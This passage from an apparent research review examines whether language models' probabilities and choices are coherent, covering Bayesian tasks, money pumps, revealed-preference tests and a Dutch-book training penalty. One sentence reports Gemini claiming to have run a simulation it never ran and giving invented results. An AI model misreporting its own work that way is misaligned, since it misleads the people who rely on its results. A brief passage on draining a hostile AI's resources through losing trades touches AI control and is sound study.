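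The first task was 20 Questions, where the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. After each reply, it rates how well each candidate animal fits all the replies so far. Filbry and colleagues compared these ratings with those calculated by applying Bayes' theorem to the model's own probabilities for the individual replies, such as the probability that a kiwi swims. This tests whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, which they can be even if they are inaccurate.

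In the second task, ProteinWorld, the model identifies an invented protein from laboratory measurements. The prompt gives the initial probability of each protein and the exact distribution of its properties, so the model's answer can be compared with the correct one.

#### Without reasoning

In both tasks, five models that answered without reasoning diverged from Bayes' theorem after only a few observations. An ideal Bayesian that chose its own questions or experiments ended up with at least 30 percentage points more probability on the true answer.

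The stronger models often ranked the proteins correctly but got the probabilities wrong. After one measurement in an example world, Gemma 4 assigned a probability of 64.3% to the protein Xylocorein and 35.7% to Nebulase, when the correct figures were 96.7% and 3.3%. With reasoning on, Gemma wrote out the likelihood of the measurement for each protein, applied Bayes' theorem and got both figures exactly right.

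#### With reasoning

Reasoning brought three models close to the exact probabilities throughout the simpler version of ProteinWorld. It also helped in 20 Questions, where Gemma 4 stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

The evidence from 20 Questions is weaker because Filbry and colleagues read token probabilities from the non-reasoning models but used written probabilities from the reasoning ones. Li and colleagues' results for Qwen show that switching to written probabilities can more than halve the incoherence without any reasoning. ProteinWorld does not have this problem, because all the models wrote out their probabilities.

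*Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* also reports large gains from extended reasoning when models draw conclusions from evidence, but only modest gains when they choose what evidence to gather.

Longer reasoning does not necessarily make a model more coherent. In Potash's experiment, the two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, and wordings of the same question that prompted more reasoning did not produce smaller residuals. All seven models tested reasoned to some extent, so the experiment does not measure the effect of turning reasoning on. Most of the benefit comes from doing the calculation once. Filbry and colleagues saw models use thousands of tokens to recheck a correct answer.

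#### With code

The harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the answer, so a solver needs to estimate it from many random samples. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities after two experiments in an example world, next to reference values that Filbry and colleagues obtained by simulation.

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.102 | 0.372 | 0.360 |
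| Glycorectin | 0.008 | 0.214 | 0.216 |
| Luminase | 0.043 | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.847 | 0.266 | 0.261 |

Without code, Gemini recognized that simulation was the right method, but then described running one and reported invented results. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it made rough approximations and gave both Luminase and Somatoplexin a probability of zero. This is a serious mistake because Bayes' theorem multiplies the old probability by a factor based on the new evidence, so no later observation can raise a zero. With code, Gemini wrote a correct simulation and came close to the reference values.

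### Coherent beliefs or coherent calculations

A model could answer coherently because it holds one set of credences and bases every answer on it. It could also calculate each answer afresh, and its answers would still agree if it started from the same information and used the right method each time.

Most of this evidence favours the calculation explanation. The models Potash tested were almost perfectly coherent on simple items that put every number in the prompt, because each separate context then started from the same numbers. The models Filbry and colleagues tested improved when they could see their earlier answers, write out their working or run code.

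An error by DeepSeek shows how such coherence can fail. One of Potash's items gave a table of batteries from two production lines. Technicians had charged most batteries from the older line slowly, and slowly charged batteries from that line kept their capacity unusually well. DeepSeek had to give the probability that a random battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. It answered 0.6735, the success rate among batteries that the technicians had chosen to charge slowly. The correct answer, 0.605, weights each line's success rate under slow charging by that line's share of all the batteries. DeepSeek gave the correct shares and success rates in other contexts, so its error was using the wrong formula.

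Calculation can't explain everything, since a model that reads "usually" has to choose a number itself. GPT-6.1 Sol's low residuals on verbal items suggest that it has a stable habit of interpreting such words as similar numbers in separate contexts. Because Potash invented the people and places, the test reveals little about any credences the models formed about the real world in training.

A model might also hold coherent probabilities that its answers don't express. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) extracted probabilities from models' internal representations of events and their complements. These were more coherent than the models' stated probabilities, and close to the true ones. But the extraction method imposed the rules of probability, which may explain some of the coherence. *Why Do LLMs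 Struggle in Strategic Play?* avoids imposing coherence by comparing how internal and stated beliefs change during a game. In early rounds, internal beliefs followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than stated ones, but updating deteriorated as the games went on.

A pattern inside a model can be coherent without being a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that many structures inside a network will be roughly coherent, so researchers should also check whether a candidate belief is accurate, works the same way across subjects and guides what the model does. Whether it guides what the model does is separate from whether it is coherent, because someone can sincerely hold beliefs that break the laws of probability, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out.

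Calculating coherently from bad inputs can also make answers worse. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to update on evidence. Rules of thumb often led to better results on the task than methods that came close to Bayes' theorem. They infer that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world were wrong, so exact calculation carried the errors through to the answer. Potash similarly found that the figure implied by a model's other answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases.

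If a model's answers are coherent because it calculates them, their coherence is weak evidence that the pretraining loss made separate answers agree. The loss may have helped by teaching models the rules of probability, and post-training may have taught them to apply those rules step by step. Neither would give two conversations the same starting probability when the question doesn't supply one. For AI systems that do scientific research, Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of the current probabilities so that each new conversation starts from the same numbers.

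## Whether the pressure reaches preferences

People also ask language models to make choices, such as which of two job offers to accept or how to divide a budget. Choices can be inconsistent too, as when someone pays to swap tea for juice, then juice for coffee, then coffee for tea. The pretraining loss does even less to reduce this kind of inconsistency than it does to reduce contradictory forecasts.

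### Predicting a choice and making one

A proper score penalises contradictory rain forecasts by comparing them with the weather that follows. No comparable outcome shows whether tea is better than coffee. If a training text contains the question "Tea or coffee?" followed by "Tea", the log loss measures only how well the model predicted the writer's choice. If 60% of writers choose tea in that context, the loss is lowest when the model gives tea a probability of 0.6.

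The dominance theorem covers predictions about a writer's preferences. Suppose a writer has a consistent ranking of three options and answers three questions about them. Let x be the model's probability that the writer picks A over B, y that the writer picks B over C, and z that the writer picks A over C. Consistency rules out two of the eight combinations of answers, such as picking A over B and B over C but C over A. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the other six, which are the points where x + y − z lies between 0 and 1. A model that gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 is incoherent because x + y − z is 1.7, and some other forecast would have a lower log loss whatever the writer's ranking.

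But the forecast (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) is coherent, because x + y − z is 0.8. A model with these probabilities that always picks the likelier option will have cyclic preferences, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### A cycle built from consistent rankings

Goldstein uses these numbers in an example. A model divides its probability among four rankings of A, B and C, each of them consistent.

| Ranking | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
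|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| Likeliest answer | | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) |

A trader could use this cycle as a money pump by charging the model a small fee, in separate conversations, to swap A for C, C for B and B for A.

Goldstein argues that the architecture of language models guarantees such cycles, but this argument depends on the same kind of assumptions as his argument about probabilities. If one ranking has more than half the probability, it determines all three answers, so they are consistent. He accepts that much depends on whether the rankings to which a model gives probability largely agree. In any mixture of consistent rankings, the three probabilities around a cycle add up to at most 2, so they average no more than two thirds. Such a mixture therefore couldn't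 explain a cycle in which the model had 90% confidence at each step.

A user can repair Goldstein's inconsistent forecasts by asking each question many times and averaging the replies, but this doesn't work for choices. If the software draws answers at random, three answers form a cycle 28% of the time in this example, slightly more often than if each answer were a coin toss. Taking the majority reply to each question produces the cycle almost every time.

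Averaging values instead of counting votes would help. If the first option in each ranking gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0, then A, B and C each average 1 point. A model that averaged this way would be indifferent between them and would not pay for any of the swaps.

Goldstein's further claim that, with random drawing, any two rankings are enough for a cycle is too strong. If the rankings are A, B, C and A, C, B, A always beats B and C, so no cycle is possible. The model could still pay to swap C for B in one conversation and B for C in the next.

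Within a single conversation, the model could stay consistent by choosing A over C after choosing A over B and B over C. Goldstein compares this to "resolute" choosers, who stick to earlier decisions even when they now prefer something else.

### The argument from exploitation

Another argument for coherence doesn't rely on the training loss. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) starts from money pumps, which are series of trades that predictably leave someone worse off. On this argument, anyone who avoids all such losses must be maximising expected utility, which means giving each outcome a value and choosing the action with the highest probability-weighted average value. Advanced AI systems with preferences would therefore be under some pressure to become coherent.

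*There are no coherence theorems* objects that the theorem usually cited here doesn't mention exploitation. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people whose preferences satisfy certain axioms act as if they maximise expected utility. Money pumps are a separate attempt to show why anyone should satisfy the axioms. Critics reply that a person with foresight would foresee the loss and refuse the first trade. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) argues that other money pumps work even against people with foresight, and that the resolute strategy of sticking to an earlier plan also has problems.

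Even if Gustafsson is right, the argument shows only what an incoherent agent stands to lose. AI Impacts lists four further conditions that must hold before the agent changes: it can detect the inconsistency, the likely losses are large enough to matter to it, it treats them as a reason to become coherent, and it can alter its own preferences. The pressure to become coherent might often be too weak to matter.

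Training makes some of these conditions unnecessary. The training program adjusts the parameters whenever that improves the score, so the model doesn't have to notice anything or want to change. But this works only if the losses occur during training and lower the reward.

Pretraining involves no trades, so it does not penalise cyclic preferences through trading losses. In post-training, a rater who sees a single answer cannot tell that it is part of a cycle. A developer who trained a model to trade and rewarded it for its final wealth would penalise the cycles that other traders exploited. But a loss of three pence in one episode out of ten thousand lowers the average by only 0.0003 pence, and what the model learned from trading shares might not generalise to choices between job offers.

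Goldstein thinks exploitability could be useful. If an AI system turned against people, they could take away its resources by repeatedly offering it losing trades. This would work only while the system considered each offer separately, so he suggests that short conversations may be safer.

AI Impacts points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A person who trades in circles, for example, may simply enjoy trading. Every test of preferences therefore has to fix the options in advance and assume that nothing else about the situation matters.

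### Afriat's theorem

Economists have a test that works on ordinary purchases. Suppose someone has $10 a week for fruit. In the first week apples cost $1 and pears $2, and they buy 2 apples and 4 pears. In the second week apples cost $2 and pears $1, and they buy 4 apples and 2 pears.

Each purchase costs $10. In the first week, the person could have bought the second week's basket of fruit for $8, and in the second week they could have bought the first week's basket for less than $10. If more fruit is always better, no stable ranking of the two baskets explains both purchases.

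The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this one, including those that run through a chain of purchases. Afriat's theorem, which Andrews sets out, is that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. If the choices satisfy GARP, no further test of the same data can show that they are inconsistent with maximising utility. De Finetti's theorem is the analogous result for probabilities.

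The usual measure of how badly choices fail the test is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). The test is relaxed to count a chosen basket as preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than a fraction e of the budget. The CCEI is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear, which is 0.8 in the fruit example. A trader could also exploit this shopper by buying each basket in the week when it costs $8 and selling it to them at the other week's price of $10, for a total profit of $4 on sales of $20. Economists have based a second family of measures, called money-pump indices, on profits like this.

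*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how GPT-3.5, an early model, divided budgets in four areas: risky investments, payments at different times, sharing with another person, and food. According to Andrews, the average CCEI was above 0.997 in every area. Human subjects scored lower. Changing the model's stated age or gender, or the randomness of its answers, made little difference, but changing the wording of the choice made more.

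These scores are less impressive than they look. As Andrews notes, each decision involved only two goods and there were relatively few budgets. With two goods, any violation of GARP includes a contradiction between two purchases, so a cycle that needs at least three choices, like Goldstein's, cannot occur. A model can also get a perfect CCEI of 1 by always spending half its money on each good, whatever the goods are, because those choices maximise the product of the two quantities.

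Later models did not all match that result. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) ran 100 simulations on risk and 100 on sharing with a GPT model, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. All four chose more consistently than simulated random choosers, but Llama was less consistent than people when choosing between risks.

Andrews reports that Wen (2025) gave models roles such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" and found that their choices satisfied GARP substantially less often. Different experts may reasonably have different preferences, so Andrews recommends testing each role separately. If choices are also less consistent within a single role, giving a model a fixed persona is not a reliable way to make its preferences coherent.

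### Utilities fitted to thousands of choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

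They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. The outcome with the higher mean is always the likelier choice, so this formula can't produce Goldstein's cycle. A good fit is therefore evidence that such cycles are rare.

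The fit improved steadily with scale. The researchers also sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles directly. Random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%.

Larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. The utility they gave to a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, was nearer to the average utility of its prizes. This held even when the model had to supply the probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average over the individual candidates. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

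Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. The low rate of cycles is strong evidence against the idea that predicting text makes a model's choices highly circular. But two features of the design make the test easier to pass. Combining both orders of the options hides one kind of inconsistency, because a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent. Many comparisons among the 500 very different outcomes also have an answer that nearly all writers would give, so the close disagreements that Goldstein's cycle requires may be uncommon.

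Another of their results points to inconsistency over time. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to five years. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, where the value of a payment t months away is proportional to 1/(1 + kt). This curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

Hyperbolic discounting can reverse preferences over time. With k = 0.2 per month, someone prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 in a month, but prefers $1,150 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve. They would pay today to secure the later payment, and a year from now they would pay again to switch back.

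### Base models and chat models

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) compared the choices of five Llama base models with those of their chat versions. It used gambles that psychologists had designed to produce cyclic preferences in people. One set runs in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Neighbouring gambles have similar odds, so people may choose the larger prize each time, yet prefer the better odds when they compare the first gamble with the last.

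The models made 60,000 choices, each with a single token, and the researchers applied two standards to them. The stricter one for Goldstein's purposes is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a model that usually picks A over B and B over C also usually picks A over C. Goldstein's example fails this standard but passes the other, which requires only that some mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the choices.

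The evidence favoured a violation in only 11 of 600 tests, all of them in chat versions. Pretraining alone evidently doesn't make cyclic preferences inevitable, and post-training may introduce some. But the base models showed no violations partly because of how the test works. A model that chose at random, or always picked the gamble on the left, would choose each gamble about half the time once the two orders were combined, which satisfies the mixture standard even though the model has no preference.

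*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures a related gap with a completeness index, which is the probability that the model's answer is one of the offered options. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.5, "B" 0.3 and everything else 0.2, the index is 0.8. Within one context, ranking the options by token probability cannot produce a cycle, because each option has a single probability. Cycles can appear only between contexts, as with probabilities.

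Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, compared models' beliefs and preferences using experiments that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger or more advanced models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs, but less rational and more human-like answers to questions about preferences.

One would expect this if a model's beliefs are corrected by facts while its preferences are copied from writers. It doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because a human bias need not make preferences cyclic. Someone who dislikes losses more than they like equal gains can still rank options consistently.

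Language models can also be money-pumped in practice. Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) found that sequences of trades can extract value from models by exploiting their intransitive preferences. Finding such a sequence proves that a model's preferences are inconsistent somewhere, but not that this happens often.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Avoiding cycles is only one of the four axioms behind expected utility. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on all of them:

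- Completeness: for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.
- Independence: someone who prefers Rome to Oslo also prefers a coin toss between Rome and staying at home to a coin toss between Oslo and staying at home.

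Models that wrote out their reasoning satisfied the axioms more often in every family tested. Those that answered directly often failed even basic requirements, and Tak and colleagues see no basis for using them in economic experiments that assume stable preferences.

They then examined one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, more closely. It chose almost exactly by expected value. A model that chooses this way would take a 10% chance of $100, worth $10 on average, over a certain $5. Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred a gamble with known 50% odds to one with unknown odds. If a model did this whichever side of the unknown gamble it had to bet on, it would be acting as if each side had less than a 50% chance, which is inconsistent with any single credence.

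Prompts that told the model to feel an emotion lowered its consistency only modestly, but they changed what it chose. When the prompt called for even mild fear, the model refused every gamble.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar contrast in how models choose between gambles. Their choices are almost completely rational when they reason in writing, but without written reasoning the choices are noisy and sometimes don't depend on the probabilities at all.

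### Acting on stated probabilities

A model could have coherent probabilities and coherent preferences and still fail to connect them. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested this with bets. They asked seven post-trained models for the probability of events on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet according to its own beliefs, maximising either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money.

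If a model assigns an event a 70% probability and the market price implies 60%, the model should bet on the event. It should stake its whole bankroll to maximise expected money, but only (0.7 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 25%, to maximise the expected logarithm of its bankroll.

At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its stated belief favoured, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. With the logarithmic goal, most models would have been closer to the right amount if they had bet nothing. Most of the models bet correctly on artificial cases such as a fair coin, so an inability to work out bets doesn't explain these errors.

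A model might reasonably revise its probability after seeing the market's figure, which could explain small bets but not bets on the opposite side. A model that moves from 70% part of the way towards the market's 60% still gives the event a higher probability than the market does. The bets under the two goals mostly agreed in direction, with a correlation of about 85% to 90%. The models therefore seem to base their bets on something fairly stable that differs from the probabilities they state.

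Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they changed them. A consistent model should defend its confident answers more often than its less confident ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that confidence and the rate of defending answers always rise together, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. Llama 3.1 scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions when the researchers measured its confidence by token probabilities, so it was more likely to abandon answers in which it had seemed more confident.

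In these bets the researchers chose the goal. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a test that works for any goal. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked, in separate contexts, for the probability of a disease and for a decision: diagnose it, rule it out, or defer. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, then among patients given the same probability, those who have the disease should be no more likely to be diagnosed with it than those who don't. If they are more likely to be, the decision must depend on information that the stated probability leaves out.

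All 16 combinations of model and disease failed this test, but by very different amounts. Knowing whether the patient was actually ill improved predictions of DeepSeek R1's decisions about feverish children by 23%. The improvement was only 0.2% for the diabetes decisions of GPT-5 with high reasoning.

Another check, much easier to pass, was whether the model becomes more willing to diagnose the disease than to rule it out as the stated probability rises. Fifteen of the 16 combinations showed no significant exception to this pattern.

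Some of the failures may come from noise. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the stated probabilities typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If the decision depends on a steadier internal estimate, patients with the same stated probability will differ in that estimate, and the sicker ones will receive more diagnoses. The researchers conclude that stated probabilities can be a useful guide to a model's decisions once they have been checked for the task at hand. They also found that the models whose decisions best fitted their stated probabilities were not reliably the ones whose probabilities obeyed the laws of probability, so improving one kind of coherence may leave the other unchanged.

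### Other sources of coherent preferences

Written reasoning can't explain all of the consistency in these experiments, because the models that Mazeika and colleagues tested answered with a single letter. Another possible explanation is that models imitate people. Most people would rather receive a parrot than lose a leg, and a model that predicts what people write will rank such outcomes consistently. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities. They suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the cause, but did not test this.

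A language model that imitates human writers chooses consistently where the writers agree, or where the context shows whose preferences to follow. It also copies people's inconsistencies, as the hyperbolic discounting in larger models suggests.

Post-training doesn't necessarily supply pressure toward consistent preferences either. Developers often train a reward model that gives every response a single score, and single scores can't form a cycle, but the reward model scores responses to a given prompt, so the scores can change with the options offered. "A" can score higher than "B" when the user offers A or B, "B" higher than "C" when the user offers B or C, and "C" higher than "A" when the user offers A or C. Like the log loss, the reward treats each context separately. In that case, pushing all the probability onto the best-rated answer to each question would make the cycle more reliable.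 The violations Song and colleagues found only in chat versions fit this possibility, though eleven cases are too few to establish it.

Reasoning has the clearest experimental support as a source of coherent choices. A model that works out the expected value of each gamble uses the same formula every time, and choices that maximise one quantity are always transitive. The model can calculate expected value when the prompt states the sums of money and the odds. In a choice between two job offers, however, it has to assign its own value to a shorter commute, and that value may differ in the next conversation.

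## Training models to be coherent

The pretraining loss and the usual post-training rewards score each answer in its own context. To make separate answers agree, a developer can add a term to the training objective that compares them. Earlier researchers penalised models for answering paraphrases differently or for breaking rules on a fixed list. In 2026, researchers began to use the Dutch book as the penalty.

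### A penalty that compares two answers

If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 when asked whether it will rain and 0.6 when asked whether it will stay dry, a bettor can make an arbitrage profit of 0.15. A developer can penalize this incoherence by adding the profit, multiplied by a weight λ, to the ordinary loss.

The right change to one answer now depends on the other, a dependence that nothing in the pretraining loss creates. If the model answers 0.6 to the dry question, the two answers sum to more than 1, so training lowers the rain answer. If it answers 0.2 instead, the sum is less than 1, and training raises the same rain answer.

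The penalty also doesn't require correct answers, so a developer can apply it to questions about 2030 or about invented people. Unlike log loss, it corrects small contradictions as strongly as large ones, because the slope of the profit is the same when the probabilities sum to 1.01 as when they sum to 1.3.

The weakness of this penalty is that it is zero for every pair of answers that sums to 1. The pairs (0.55, 0.45), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.01, 0.99) all score equally well, regardless of the weather forecast.

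### Dragonevskiy's training loop

Dragonevskiy built a training method around this penalty and tested it in September 2026. Each round has five steps.

1. A program fills in templates to produce related statements, such as a claim about which of two rivers is longer and the negation of that claim. Some statements concern real places and others concern invented ones. The program knows which combinations of true and false are possible, because it wrote the statements.
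2. The model gives a probability for each statement in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The program reads these from the probabilities of the first answer token.
3. A bettor finds the most profitable bets against these probabilities. It can bet on a statement together with its negation, or on the same statement in both formats.
4. The program adds the bettor's profit, multiplied by λ, to a loss for answering factual questions correctly.
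5. For statements whose truth is known, the program also adds a Brier term, μ(p − t)², where p is the model's probability and t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Statements about invented places have no such term.

The main experiment used a post-trained Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and set λ to 0.3 and μ to 0.5. Dragonevskiy compared this training with training on the factual questions alone, and later with training on the facts plus the Brier term but no bettor. The figures are averages over ten runs of each kind, for statements not in the training set.

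| | Original model | Facts only | Facts and Brier term | Facts, Brier term and bettor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation incoherence (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Cross-format profit (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity incoherence (mean) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | – | 0.0015 |
| Correct on new facts | 55% | 83% | – | 85% |
| Correct on chains of comparisons | 73% | 94% | – | 91% |

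A negation incoherence of 0.282 means that the sum of the two probabilities differs from 1 by 0.56. With the bettor, the typical gap fell to 0.003. The improvement across formats was smaller. A profit of 0.116 means that the Russian and English answers differ by 23 percentage points on average. The bettor reduced this difference to 8 points.

The Brier term alone cut negation incoherence by more than half, which explains part of the first result. It scores a statement and its negation against the same fact, which is the situation the dominance theorem covers. But it did not improve agreement between formats, so that improvement came from the bettor. This matters most for the theorem on disagreeing authors, which predicts that contradictions between styles of asking will remain after training on text.

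#### Facts without coherence

Training on facts alone raised accuracy from barely above chance to 83%, but it made the model's answers about transitivity five times as incoherent. The transitivity tests use three statements, such as "a is higher than b", "b is higher than c" and "a is higher than c", and none of the training methods targeted these tests. In the first experiment, incoherence on "and" statements also rose, from 0.070 to 0.118.

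Training on facts may not make a model more coherent, even though accurate answers tend to be coherent. A model with 83% accuracy still makes many errors, and if training makes it more confident about everything, it can contradict itself more sharply on the facts it still gets wrong. Dragonevskiy did not test this explanation.

With the bettor, transitivity incoherence fell below that of the original model in the main experiment. He had predicted that the benefit would not spread to groups of three statements, because a bettor limited to pairs exerts no direct pressure on them. The benefit did not clearly spread to "and" statements, and he suggests that the vocabulary, such as "higher than", carries over rather than the logical pattern.

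#### Repairing answers without training

Moving a model's answers to the nearest coherent ones, without changing the model itself, takes less compute than training. When Dragonevskiy did this with the original model's answers, the share of correct answers rose from 53% to 61% on negation pairs but fell from 50% to 47% on pairs of formats.

That fall doesn't contradict the theorem about Brier scores. Suppose a statement is true and the model gives it a probability of 0.6 in one format and 0.2 in the other. Changing both to 0.4, the nearest coherent answer, improves the total Brier score from 0.80 to 0.72, but it puts the model on the wrong side of one half in both formats instead of just one.

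### Coherent but uninformative answers

The first version of the experiment had a bettor but no Brier term. In two of its four runs, the answers became coherent, but accuracy on chains of comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two ways this could happen, both of which leave the bettor with no profit. A model could give every statement a probability of one half, or it could give extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but were unrelated to the truth.

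The other two runs avoided this, and one of them was as accurate as training on facts alone and far more coherent. The penalty therefore allows good solutions without favoring them over bad ones. When he added the Brier term, eight of ten runs met his standard for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it.

The Brier term may not explain all of the improvement. In the second version he also saved the model every 200 steps and kept the copy with the best combination of accuracy and coherence on a separate set of questions, which would discard some collapsed copies even without the Brier term. The lower weight on the bettor seems less important, since four runs with the Brier term and the original weight of 1 were also accurate.

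#### Near-total confidence

Uninformative coherence can also arise without any coherence training. Before his experiments, Dragonevskiy measured four post-trained models on 600 groups of statements. He had decided to abandon the project if every model's median incoherence was below 0.05. All four medians were below that threshold, at 0.024, 0.000 and 0.0001 for the Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively, and 0.019 for SmolLM3, a model from another family.

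He accepted this result for incoherence within a single format, then examined what the median had hidden. A model that answers "yes" with certainty to everything passes most of these tests. It gives 1 to both versions of a paraphrase, 1 to "A", "B" and "A and B", and 1 to all three comparisons in a transitivity test. It fails only the negation test, where its incoherence is 0.5, the highest possible.

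The largest Qwen model came close to this on some subjects. It was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but on mountain heights and river lengths its median incoherence, in tests of negation and paraphrase, was 0.43 and 0.48.

To see how far confidence explained the low medians, he scored each answer from 0 for a probability of 50% to 1 for complete certainty. A probability of 90% scores 0.53, and 99% scores 0.92. The largest Qwen model scored close to 1 almost everywhere. Its tenth percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the test, so about nine in ten of its probabilities were either 95% or higher or 5% or lower. Larger models therefore looked more coherent partly because they were more confident.

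This is not true of SmolLM3, which was much more confident about real places than about invented ones, as it should be. Dragonevskiy suspects that Qwen's post-training caused the difference.

Matta and colleagues found the same effect in a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. They asked it two-step questions and compared its confidence in the full answer with its confidence in the second step alone, given the answer to the first. The second step alone is easier, so the model should be at least as confident about it. The model broke this rule on 4.9% of questions when it wrote out its confidence. The rate was 31%, as mentioned earlier, when the researchers measured confidence by how often 16 attempts gave the same answer.

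The written confidence figures did better because nearly all of them were close to 100%, which leaves little room for one to exceed another. They failed a different test. The figures for the different answers the model gave to the same question should have added up to 1, but the total was off by about 5 on average because the model was nearly certain of each answer.

A low incoherence score is hard to interpret without measuring the answers' confidence and accuracy. The probabilities can also be misread. In one of Dragonevskiy's early runs, a Cyrillic letter that marked an answer option shared a token with the start of the Russian word for "true", which reversed some of the results. A training program with this error would train the model using the wrong probabilities.

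### Larger models and new wordings

The same settings worked less well at 7 billion parameters. Negation incoherence fell from 0.118 to zero, but the profit across formats fell only from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of Dragonevskiy's target of halving it. The training also failed his stability criterion. One of the four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts, another narrowly missed the standard, and the other two were sound.

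He then tried a smaller weight on the bettor and, separately, a larger weight on the Brier term, with two runs for each setting. All four runs were stable. This suggests that the weights need adjusting for each model size, but four runs are too few to show that adjustment will always work.

The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from another family. The profit across formats halved, from 0.125 to 0.061, and accuracy on facts rose from 78% to 82%. The median negation incoherence fell almost to zero, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. Since no pair can score above 0.5, at least 15% of the pairs must still have been incoherent.

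To check whether Phi-3.5 had only learned to react to one phrase, he tested it with the Russian for "it is false that", where the training had used "it is not the case that". Median incoherence was 0.005, compared with 0.126 after training on facts alone, so most of the improvement carried over to the new wording, although incoherence was hundreds of times higher than for the familiar phrase.

#### A bettor that has to find the bets

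In these experiments, the bettor knew which statements were related. Ordinary text doesn't come with that information, so Dragonevskiy also trained a small network to find the bets itself. The network received eight pairs of statements at a time. Four were real opportunities, and four were decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. Bets on a decoy can never guarantee a profit, because the two statements can be true or false in any combination.

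The network's only inputs were the probabilities and surface features, such as negation words and the number of shared words. It learned to put 75% of its stakes on the real pairs, up from about 50%, and the language model it trained became about as coherent as one trained with the perfect bettor. Its accuracy on chains of comparisons was lower, at 74%.

All of this is one author's work on models with at most 7 billion parameters and sentences from a small set of templates. It is unknown whether the coherence would extend to the questions people type into a chatbot.

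### Rewarding coherence or accuracy

Matta and colleagues used a similar penalty with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Their method uses four templates for logically related questions and lowers the reward when a Dutch book is possible. They compared it with fine-tuning on the Brier score, which rewards confidence that matches labelled correct answers. The Dutch-book reward made the model's confidence more coherent, both on questions like those in training and on unfamiliar ones.

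A method usually does best on the measure it was trained on, so the result on unfamiliar questions is more informative. That result agrees with Dragonevskiy's finding that the Brier term alone did not make answers match across formats. Correct labels help with coherence, but a penalty that compares answers adds a benefit that labels don't provide.

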